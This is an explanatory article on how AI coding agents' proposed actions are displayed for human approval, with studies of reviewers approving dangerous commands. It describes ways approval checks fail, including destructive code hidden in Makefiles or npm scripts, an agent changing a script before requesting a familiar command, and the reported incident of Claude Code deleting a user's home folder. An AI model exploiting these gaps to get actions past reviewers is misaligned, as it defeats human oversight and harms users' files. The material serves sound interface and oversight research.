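# How to show people what an AI agent proposes to do so that they can judge it

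## What a person sees when an agent asks for approval

An approval request is a screen or message in which software shows a person an AI agent's next action and waits for them to allow or refuse it. It appears when the agent is about to run a command, change a file, send an email or spend money. The person typically sees a few lines of text and some buttons. Depending on the product, the text may be the exact command, a form with labelled fields, or a sentence or two in which the agent explains what it is doing. The person often has little else to go on, so the format may affect whether they judge the action before approving it.

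### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a file editor, a browser or an email account. The model itself produces only text, some of which the tools turn into actions. *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for Anthropic's coding agent, describes the work as a loop in which the model gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats, sometimes for dozens of actions in a row. The program around the model, known as the harness, provides the tools and manages what information the model receives.

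Each action the agent proposes is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on the same agent, lists the arguments. A call to the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, has a command, a description and a timeout. A call to the Edit tool has a file path, the old text and the new text that will replace it. If the person approves, the call runs with exactly the arguments proposed.

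A shell is a program that runs other programs as instructed by a line of text. For instance, the line `rm -rf build` deletes the folder `build` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The difference between shell commands and file edits matters a great deal to a reviewer, because an edit specifies its changes in the call itself, while a shell command can start code whose behaviour the command text does not reveal (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Shall We Approve?*, 2026).

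Many agents also work inside a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both filesystem isolation, which confines the agent to certain folders, and network isolation, which confines it to approved servers. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send private keys to a stranger, and without filesystem isolation, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Approval is still useful when an agent is sandboxed. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands write to the working directory, which usually contains the user's own work.

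### From the user's request to execution

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a program's build files and recompile it. The model inspects the project and produces a call to the Bash tool with `make clean && make` in the command field. Before running the command, the harness compares the call with any rules the user or their organisation has stored. Claude Code first checks rules that forbid a call, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow it.

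If no rule determines whether an action needs approval, the session's permission mode does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the agent can read project files freely but must stop before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. When the agent stops, execution pauses until the person responds. The application receives the tool's name and arguments and uses them to create the screen that the person sees.

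If the person approves, the tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. If the person refuses, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives the refusal with any reason the person gave and may try another approach. Developers can also offer a less familiar option, which lets the person edit the arguments before approving. The harness then returns the result of the edited call to the model without indicating that the arguments were changed.

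The harness determines what will run, but the application's developer decides how to display it. Anthropic's sample code for developers shows a shell command as three short lines (tool, command, description) followed by a yes-or-no question, and it shows a file edit as raw fields. Another developer could show the same edit as coloured lines of old and new text.

### The parts of an approval request

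An approval request can contain six kinds of information:

- the literal action, meaning the exact command or call that will run
- its target, such as a file, a recipient, a server or a bank account
- the other arguments, such as an amount, an attachment or a time limit
- the reason the agent wants to do it
- the effects, meaning what will be different afterwards and whether anyone can reverse it
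- the buttons, meaning the answers on offer and how far each one reaches

Few screens show all six. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces the prompt that Claude Code displays when the agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt is titled "Bash command" and shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval. The user then decides whether to proceed by choosing one of four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to automatic review; or no. The prompt therefore includes the literal action, a short description of it and the buttons, but it doesn't give a reason for the action or describe its effects.

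A person can easily miss that the agent writes the description in this prompt and that the second button allows more than the proposed action. The description is one of the arguments in the tool call, and a wrong description would not change the command. The second button stores a rule for `npm test *`, where the star stands for any further text, and the rule applies in later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The equivalent permission for file edits ends with the session. Claude Code offers the lasting options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

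*User authorized actions* (2025, last revised September 2026), a set of guidelines for designers from Amazon Web Services' design system, Cloudscape, describes a more elaborate layout. The dialog has a title that names the action, an optional description, the full command in a code block when it is too long for the title, an expandable section for parameters, and a selector for how long the permission lasts (this time, this chat, or always). Under the guidelines, designers should match the effort of approving an action to its risk and make clear, before the person answers, whether a change is reversible.

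In the guidelines' worked examples, what the person sees varies with the action. For a deployment, the person sees the service, version and destination in separate fields, and reads that traffic will move over about ten minutes and that rollback remains possible for 24 hours. For the deletion of three databases, the person has much more to judge by than the command alone: the name of each database, a statement that the deletion is permanent, and a warning that live services still depend on two of them.

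The guidelines do not, however, explain how the software would know these things. One of their examples is again `npm test`, with the assurance that the command modifies no files and publishes nothing. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored as "test". The assurance is true of most projects, but the command itself does not guarantee it for any particular one.

### One proposal in five formats

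The request to remove the build files and recompile has the same weakness, and here it is more dangerous. `make`, a common tool for building software, reads a file called the Makefile, which lists named targets and the commands for each. `make clean` runs whatever commands the Makefile lists under "clean". By convention, these delete files that the compiler can produce again, but nothing enforces this. The `&&` means that the second command, plain `make`, starts only if the first succeeds.

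Wu and colleagues use this command to motivate Caper, a system that tries out each command in a sandbox before an automated approver decides on it. They imagine two workspaces that differ only in their Makefiles. In the harmless one, "clean" deletes the `build/` folder. In the destructive one, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the repository's history. The table shows what a person might see in each, with wording invented for illustration.

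| Format | Harmless workspace | Destructive workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Raw command | `make clean && make` | `make clean && make` |
| Diff | No file edits proposed | No file edits proposed |
| Structured preview | Tool: Bash. Folder: `~/app`. Command: `make clean && make`. Time limit: 2 minutes | Tool: Bash. Folder: `~/app`. Command: `make clean && make`. Time limit: 2 minutes |
| Consequence description | Deletes `build/`, which the compiler can produce again, then rebuilds the program | Deletes all source code in `src/` and the repository history in `.git/`, leaving no source in `src/` to rebuild from |
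| Agent's rationale | "You asked for a fresh build, so I will clear out the old build files first and then recompile." | "You asked for a fresh build, so I will clear out the old build files first and then recompile." |

A raw command is the exact text that the shell will run. A diff shows the lines that a proposed edit would add and remove. A structured preview lists the action's arguments in labelled fields. A consequence description states what the action would change in the world, rather than how it works. A rationale gives reasons for the action and is usually written by the agent.

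Only the consequence description differs between the two columns. With any of the other formats, a person would have to open the Makefile to find out which workspace would be affected.

The diff is empty because this proposal edits nothing through the file editor, even though it may delete hundreds of files. If the agent itself had changed the Makefile earlier, an approval request for that edit would have shown `rm -rf build/` replaced with `rm -rf src/ .git/`, and an attentive reader could have rejected it. The agent would not have requested approval for this change if the Makefile already contained it when the agent started.

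The agent's rationale is fluent and refers correctly to what the user asked for, but in the destructive workspace it is badly wrong about what will happen. The agent need not be deceitful to write it, because an agent that has not read the Makefile has no basis for writing a different rationale for each workspace.

The consequence description looks clearly best partly because the table assumes that it is correct. Writing a correct one requires someone or something to read the Makefile correctly, or to run the command where it can do no damage. If the agent guessed from the command text instead, it would presumably give the reassuring description in both columns.

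Wu and colleagues constructed the example as an illustration, and Makefiles that delete their own repository must be very rare. A person who approves `make clean && make` without looking will nearly always be right, but the exception is harder to catch because every earlier approval went well. The other safeguards would not reliably help either. A sandbox that allows writing in the project folder also allows a command to delete `src/`. A "don't ask again" rule matches the text of a command, so it would keep approving `make clean` after someone changed the Makefile.

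### Automatic review by default

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code asked by default before running commands or modifying files, and that users approved 93% of the prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contrasted this with the agent's plans for whole tasks, 39% of which users reject. The difference suggests that users approve some kinds of request more readily than others. It doesn't establish that people judge plans better than commands, because most individual commands are routine and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

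Along with the announcement, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. Anthropic justified the change partly with a study in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands. On 28 September Anthropic extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, unless the user or organisation has configured another mode. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

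The classifier has the same problem with the two Makefiles. According to Anthropic, it reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. This prevents hostile text in a file or web page from manipulating the classifier directly, but it also means that the classifier does not see a Makefile that the agent has only read. Its default rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Running `make clean` in the destructive workspace would cause such destruction, but the classifier cannot determine that from the command alone.

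People still receive some requests. Auto mode pauses and prompts resume after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A user or an organisation can also write rules that require approval for particular commands, such as any `git push`, and anyone can switch back to Manual mode. The average request is therefore probably less routine than it used to be, because either the classifier has been blocking the agent's actions or somebody decided in advance that a person should review this kind of action. Anthropic warns against treating auto mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems on which a service runs).

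## What it takes to evaluate an action, and how evaluation is measured

A person who receives an approval request has to understand what will run, foresee its effects, compare those effects with what they asked for, and notice anything wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a similar list and points out that users have to do all this while using the agent to get their own work done.

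Suppose a user asks an agent to share a budget spreadsheet with their accountant, and the agent proposes a call that lets anyone with the link edit the file. To understand the call, the user has to know what that setting does. To foresee its effects, they have to consider who else might get the link. The accountant might forward it to an assistant, who could then change the figures. When the user compares this with their request, they can see that the call doesn't match it, because they meant to give access only to the accountant.

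Noticing a problem is a separate task because nobody tells the reviewer where to look. A reviewer who might immediately give the right answer if asked whether a stranger could open the file may still approve the call because the question never occurred to them. The problem may also be something outside the request, such as a second sheet listing everyone's salaries.

A comprehension question directs participants to the detail that matters, so someone who answers it correctly might not have noticed the problem unprompted. To measure noticing, researchers have to mix harmful proposals with harmless ones and record which ones people approve.

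### The gulf of evaluation and situation awareness

Research on older kinds of software and machinery describes much of this work. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, use the term "gulf of evaluation" for the distance between what a system displays and what a person needs to know to judge the system against their goals. In their example, someone wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level. The meter provides all the information they need, but they have to read it repeatedly and work out the rate in their head. A gauge that showed the rate directly would save them this effort.

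The approver's position is harder in one respect than that of the person at the water tank, who evaluates something that has already happened. The approver has to evaluate an action before it has any effects to observe.

Hutchins and colleagues also warn that practice can make an interface feel direct without narrowing the gulf. Someone who has answered hundreds of approval requests may find them easy to answer, but that isn't evidence that they understood the one on the screen.

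Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, published in 1995, describes how people such as pilots keep track of a changing situation. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A user who reads "anyone with the link" has perceived a fact about the spreadsheet. They comprehend it if they realise that strangers could open the spreadsheet, and they project what will happen next if they expect the accountant to forward the link. A format that hides the setting makes comprehension and projection much harder.

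The theory treats deciding as a further step after understanding, so someone can foresee an action's effects correctly and still approve it hastily. This is one reason to measure decisions as well as understanding.

### Four properties of a format

Four properties determine how much a format helps with these tasks:

- **Fidelity:** what the person sees matches what will run.
- **Intelligibility:** this particular reader can understand it.
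- **Relevance:** it shows the facts on which the decision turns.
- **Checkability:** the reader can verify its claims cheaply.

Any of these can be present without the others, as four imaginary dialogs for the spreadsheet call illustrate.

A dialog that has only fidelity shows the call exactly as the file service will receive it, with a long identifier for the spreadsheet and a numeric code for the new setting. The dialog is accurate, but the user can't read it, can't tell who will gain access, and can't quickly look up the identifier or the code.

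"I'll get the budget over to your accountant now" is intelligible, but it doesn't match the call, leaves out the link, and gives the user nothing to check.

A display can also be relevant and still be bad. The user's decision depends on whether outsiders get access, so the line "External principals added: 0" is relevant. But the zero is misleading because the software counts only named accounts, and a link has no name attached. The user may not know that a "principal" is an account or group that can hold permissions, and the dialog offers no list to inspect.

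A claim can be easy to check and still be false, unclear to most users and irrelevant to the decision. For example, a dialog about who should have access to a spreadsheet might show a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) beside a button that recomputes it. If the checksum belongs to last week's version of the spreadsheet, one click reveals the mismatch. But most users don't know what a checksum is, and the version of the file has no bearing on who should have access to it.

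Fidelity has to last until the action runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient as trusted software recorded them, rather than as the agent paraphrased them, and checking again if the arguments change after the review. Fidelity to the call is still a modest standard. The text `make clean && make` matches what the shell will receive in both of the workspaces described earlier, but it lacks relevance because the decision depends on the contents of the Makefile.

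Relevance depends on the request as well as the action. Sharing a file with anyone who has the link is harmless if the user wants to publish it. A designer can build a display around one kind of decision, but Hutchins and colleagues point out that an interface closely fitted to one task loses generality and may be awkward or useless for others. This is a problem for agents, which may edit code and book a flight in the same session.

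How checkable a description is depends on how much effort it takes to check. A description of what `make clean` will delete could link to the relevant lines of the Makefile, so that a programmer could confirm it in seconds. Without the link, the description would be just as true, but most readers would probably take it on trust. Hossain and colleagues add that a display should mark where evidence is missing. Otherwise a reader can't tell "no outsiders gain access" from "the software could not determine who gains access".

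### Why an approval rate says nothing about judgment

Anthropic's figure of 97% for approved prompts shows how often people say yes, but not whether they say yes to the right requests. If 30 out of 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, but so does a user who approves every harmful request and refuses 30 harmless ones.

To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which proposals were harmful. A product's ordinary logs don't record that, but in an experiment researchers can decide in advance which proposals will be harmful. Hossain and colleagues define the unsafe approval rate as the share of harmful proposals that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate as the same share for harmless proposals. They report both because an interface could lower the unsafe rate by making people refuse everything.

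Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, uses this pair of rates to measure separately how well a reviewer tells harmful proposals from harmless ones and how readily the reviewer approves. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study people who oversee AI. When applied to approval, the theory assumes that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who refuses it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. Harmful proposals arouse more suspicion on average, but some arouse less than some harmless ones do.

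Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that harmful and harmless proposals arouse, measured in standard deviations. Approval bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Researchers can't observe suspicion directly, so they calculate both quantities from the refusals:

d′ = z(share of harmful proposals refused) − z(share of harmless proposals refused)

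c = −½ × [z(share of harmful proposals refused) + z(share of harmless proposals refused)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means they lean towards refusing.

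The sign of c often confuses people because it depends on which answer researchers treat as "yes". Here, "yes" means a refusal, as it does in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), "yes" means accepting the AI's advice, so a negative c there indicates a tendency to accept.

### Three invented interfaces

Suppose a company tests three approval screens on the same set of proposals. The plain screen shows the tool and its arguments. The banner screen adds a red warning, "This action may be dangerous", to every request. The access screen has no banner but lists everyone who would be able to open the file.

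| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 90% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| Banner | 10% | 70% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Access | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

With the banner, people refuse 90% of harmful proposals and 30% of harmless ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.52, so d′ is 1.81 (calculated before rounding) and c is −0.38. The banner has cut unsafe approvals from 30% to 10%, but d′ is the same as with the plain screen. The banner carries no information about any particular request and has only made people refuse more often.

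People using the banner and access screens approve harmful proposals at the same rate, but those using the access screen wrongly refuse only a third as many harmless ones. The access screen is therefore clearly better, but a report that gave only the unsafe approval rate would make the two look equal.

Such shifts in bias also occur in real experiments. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found that AI recommendations changed people's bias (c) on word puzzles but had no significant effect on their discrimination (d′). In *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity cards, the rarity of fakes also changed bias but not discrimination.

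Overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it mixes discrimination with bias (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). If half of the proposals are harmful, accuracy is 80% with both the plain screen and the banner. But if the company made the banner so alarming that people refused 99% of harmful proposals, with d′ still at 1.81, they would also refuse about 70% of harmless ones. Accuracy would fall to about 65%, although their ability to tell the two apart had not changed.

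### What the measures assume

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of proposal. Researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings, but not with plain yes-or-no answers. In the email test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants rate messages on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". A study of approval requests could collect the same kind of rating before the person decides.

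Small samples cause a more practical problem, because a participant who sees six harmful proposals and refuses all six has a share of 100%, which has an infinite z value. A common remedy adds half a refusal to each count and one proposal to each total, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. This makes the estimate finite, but it is still rough.

The value of d′ also depends on both the proposals and the interface. With any given interface, researchers who plant obvious attacks will get a higher d′ than researchers who plant subtle ones. Comparing formats is therefore much more informative when people judge the same proposals in each.

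The theory doesn't imply that a neutral c is always best. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions have no cost or benefit of their own, the formula becomes:

β = (harmless proposals ÷ harmful proposals) × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a missed harm)

The reviewer should refuse when what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful proposal as from a harmless one. Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful, and approving a harmful proposal is as bad as refusing a harmless one. Then β is 99, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 should refuse only about 5% of harmful proposals and almost no harmless ones. If approving a harmful proposal is instead 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, β is 1, and the same reviewer should refuse about 82% of harmful proposals and 18% of harmless ones.

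Approving nearly everything may be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but it is a serious error when the actions include deleting databases or transferring money between banks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes overreliance, or accepting wrong AI output, as a threshold for approval that is too lenient for the stakes. That seems incomplete, because people with a well-placed threshold will also accept wrong proposals if they can't distinguish them from right ones. A warning might correct a lenient threshold, but reviewers who can't tell right proposals from wrong ones need better information.

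### Confidence and calibration

Two reviewers can make the same mistake with different degrees of confidence. A reviewer is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the decisions they call 80% certain should be correct. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) made this kind of comparison for the US Weather Bureau and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

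Brier also proposed a score for such forecasts. In the version common today, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, so its results are twice as large.

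A good score doesn't always reflect good judgment. If 3% of proposals are harmful, a user who approves everything without examining it, and is always 97% sure of being right, is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.03. In an experiment where half the proposals were harmful, the same behaviour would score 0.47, much worse than always answering 50%. A Brier score therefore means little without the share of harmful proposals and a measure of discrimination.

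Confidence matters because it affects what people do after they approve. Suppose two users approve the spreadsheet call, one 60% sure it is right and the other 95% sure. Both have made one unsafe approval, so approval rates and d′ don't distinguish them, but squared error does (0.36 for the first user and 0.90 for the second). The less confident user is more likely to check the sharing settings later and close the link. They may also ask a colleague or keep a copy of the figures.

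A format that makes people more confident when they miss an error does harm even if it changes no decisions, because it removes the doubt that might have led someone to find the error later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-person test of a redesigned display of an agent's work. Accuracy changed little, but confidence rose, most of all when people accepted a wrong answer. Higher confidence would be welcome if it came mainly with correct decisions, so a study needs to report confidence separately for correct approvals and for missed errors.

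## Raw shell commands

A raw command is arguably the most faithful format, because nobody has summarised it and no software has interpreted it before displaying it.

An accident from December 2025 shows why that matters. Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three arguments look like ordinary project folders, but the last, the two-character `~/`, stands for the user's entire home folder. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Claude wrote that the agent had included it by accident. A description of what the agent meant to do, such as "Remove the old test and planning folders", would have left out the home folder. Someone reading the literal command would at least have had a chance to notice it.

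A reader can also check a raw command without trusting the agent, by looking up each part in the manual, sending it to a colleague, or later comparing it with a log of what ran. To someone who uses Git every day, `git push --force origin main` is probably clearer than any description of it.

This argument assumes that the reader is an expert and reads the command, and neither is a safe assumption. Horowitz and Heer (2026), in *ShellVis*, present a tool for writing shell scripts. They looked for formal studies of what makes the shell difficult and found none, although other researchers had described it as hard even for experts. They also interviewed seven people with one to 20 years of shell experience, whose most common complaint was not knowing or not remembering how to do things. One used the shell just often enough to remember that a way existed, but not what it was. These people were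 writing commands, which is harder than recognising them, but someone who can't recall what a flag does will sometimes be unsure when reading it too.

Experts who read code carefully may also approve commands without reading them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. Both surveys rely on self-reports, so respondents may well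 be less careful than they said.

### What the command text doesn't show

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is sensible, but people often can't tell from a program's name whether a command will write anything.

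The program `cat` prints the contents of a file, so `cat /etc/hosts` only reads. But `cat /etc/hosts > /tmp/hosts.copy` creates or replaces a file, because `>` redirects the output to the file whose name follows it. shmulc, a blogger who hunts for security bugs, gives this example and two others that write to a file without `>`. `sort -o /tmp/hosts.sorted /etc/hosts` writes to the file given after `-o`, and `uniq /etc/hosts /tmp/hosts.unique` writes to the second file listed. Redirection can also surprise people who know what it does, because the shell empties the destination before the program starts, so `sort notes.txt > notes.txt` leaves an empty file instead of a sorted one.

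Chaining puts several commands on one line. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's account of configuring Claude Code's permissions, includes a typical harmless chain. It changes to the project's folder and then runs:

`git fetch origin && git log --oneline HEAD..origin/main | head -5`

This downloads the latest history from the server, lists the changes that the user doesn't have yet, and shows the first five. Besides `&&`, a reader has to know that `|` passes one program's output to another, and that `head` therefore shortens only the output of `git log`. Small differences in punctuation can change what a command does. If there is no folder called `build`, `cd build && ls` stops with an error, but `cd build; ls` still lists whatever folder the shell was already in. With `rm -rf *` in place of `ls`, the version with the semicolon could delete the user's project.

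Substitution runs one command and pastes its output into another. `echo "Today is $(date)"` prints the date. `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` finds whatever program is listening on network port 3000 and stops it, which developers often do after a crash. A reader can't tell from the command which program it will stop, because the shell fills in the program's process ID only when the command runs.

The shell also rewrites wildcards and variables before a program receives them. In `ls *.txt`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of all matching files. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a mathematical account of how the shell behaves, warns that this process can very easily give a command too many or too few arguments. Suppose a variable `f` contains the filename `My notes.txt`. `ls $f` looks for two files, `My` and `notes.txt`, while `ls "$f"` finds the right one. If `f`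 is empty, `ls $f` lists the whole current folder. Horowitz and Heer included a similar problem in one of their test tasks, in which a faulty script deletes the user folders named in a text file that contains a blank line. If such a script runs `rm -rf users/$name`, the blank line turns the target into `users/`, which holds everyone's folders.

Single-letter flags save typing but are hard to interpret, and the same letter can have unrelated meanings in different commands. `git push -n` simulates a push without sending anything, but `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips some of the checks the project would normally run first. A reader who has learned from the first command that `-n` means a simulation will misread the second.

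The effect of many commands depends on the folder they start in. For example, `rm -rf dist/` deletes the `dist` folder inside the current folder. The effect can also depend on what the current folder contains. In the photo-sorting example that Horowitz and Heer use to demonstrate their tool, the script moves each picture into a folder named after a year. If a folder called `2024` exists, `mv photo.jpg 2024` puts the picture inside it. If it doesn't, the same command renames the picture to `2024`, and the next picture from that year may overwrite it.

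### Commands that run code from elsewhere

A patient reader with a manual could work out redirections and flags from the command's text alone. They would also need to check the state of the machine to work out wildcards, variables and folders. Indirection is harder because the command runs code written elsewhere, which the reader also has to find and understand.

`npm run analyze`, like `npm test` and `make clean`, runs whatever the project has stored under that name, in this case in `package.json`. Some commands run stored code even though their names don't suggest it. shmulc demonstrates this with a Git hook, a small program that Git starts automatically at certain moments. The example hook writes "hook ran" to a temporary file whenever someone runs `git commit`. Another demonstration shows that `npm install`, which sounds like a download, can run a script supplied by the package it installs.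 The example script only prints "package-ran".

Even a command's name may not mean what the reader expects. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) analysed more than 2.2 million aliases, which are command names that users have defined or redefined. Some aliases replace one command with another, change its default settings or run it with higher privileges. A cautious user may, for instance, have redefined `rm` to prompt for confirmation before each deletion. An agent's shell doesn't necessarily load the user's aliases, so the `rm` in an approval request may delete files without the prompt the user expects.

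Knowing the shell well doesn't tell a person what a command will do when the code it runs is in another file. When Wu and colleagues tested Caper, they hid destructive code in scripts, Makefiles, chains of scripts and compiled programs, and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command. Automated approvers that judged commands by their text blocked both. A person who reads only the command can't tell the two apart either.

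The agent may also have written the hidden code itself. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes an agent that edits project files without needing approval and later asks to run `npm run build`. The person gets one request, for a familiar command, after the agent has changed what the command does.

Standing permissions make this worse. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let it run interpreters such as `python` or `node` without asking. An interpreter runs any program it receives, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing every shell command.

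### Anthropic's test of manual approval

In August 2026 Anthropic published the largest controlled test so far of how people respond to dangerous commands in approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

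Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

An unsafe approval rate of 86.4% is alarming, but we can't tell how well the testers distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, because Anthropic didn't report how often they refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, d′ would be about 0.8 and c about +1.5, meaning that they had some ability to recognise a dangerous command but an extremely strong tendency to approve. If they refused harmless prompts as often as dangerous ones, d′ would be zero. The classifier's discrimination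 can't be calculated from its 89% either, because the article doesn't give its rate of wrong refusals in the experiment.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early figure of 17% and the late figure of 5% come from different people. The fall fits the common idea that people stop paying attention after many similar prompts, but those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

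It is also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than developers whose files are at risk, but they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic chose both the commands and the comparison, and was using the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier.

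The experiment's main limitation as evidence about format is that it tested only raw commands. No group saw the same commands as structured previews or descriptions of consequences, so nobody can tell how many of the 910 unsafe approvals were due to the raw text. Testers who had stopped reading would have missed the danger in any format.

The same article reports that, in real use, users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans. Plans probably deserve rejection more often, since most commands are routine and a plan contains more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, and plans arrive far less often, so users have more time for each.

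Developers' accounts support this explanation. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People can see the first two kinds of problem in a plan, but a single command such as `npm test` shows them almost nothing about the agent's direction. The gap between 3% and 39% may therefore depend more on what people are deciding than on how the request presents it.

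### What looks dangerous and what is

A browser game shows in more detail which commands people suspect. Players have 60 seconds to approve or deny the commands of an imaginary coding agent. They lose points for approving threats or blocking safe commands, and each mistake freezes the game for a few seconds. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but some kinds were much easier to catch than others.

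| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a scheduled task that keeps running later | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) or running hostile code | Installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

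Of the 37 threats, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The stored script sent data to an outside server, and its text was visible in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players approved two similar commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, 48.0% and 44.9% of the time. The three commands together had a miss rate of 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the other threats of the same kind.

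Players were also suspicious of harmless commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes files that the next build will recreate, in 45% of cases, and the `kill` command for freeing port 3000 in 43% of cases. They refused the script that sent data to a stranger less often than the harmless deletion, about 35% of the time, so d′ for this pair alone is about −0.25. Two hand-picked commands are weak evidence of players' overall ability, but they do show that players can be more suspicious of a harmless command than of a harmful one.

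The game has serious limits as a guide to real work. Players chose to take part, had almost no time to read, and weren't protecting anything of their own. A few posted made-up scores directly to the server. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would normally see, and players knew to look for them. People tend to refuse more readily when harmful cases are common, so developers probably refuse `rm -rf dist/` less often than players did. Developers may also catch fewer threats. The players caught about two thirds of them, while Anthropic's testers, who had no such warning, caught fewer than one in seven.

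It also wasn't always clear which answers were wrong. The game counts `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a file of personal shell settings, as a threat because some people keep passwords or keys there. Players approved the command 45.9% of the time, and some objected that their own file contained nothing secret, which may have been true. Several of the commands are ambiguous without more context, as scalex.dev acknowledges.

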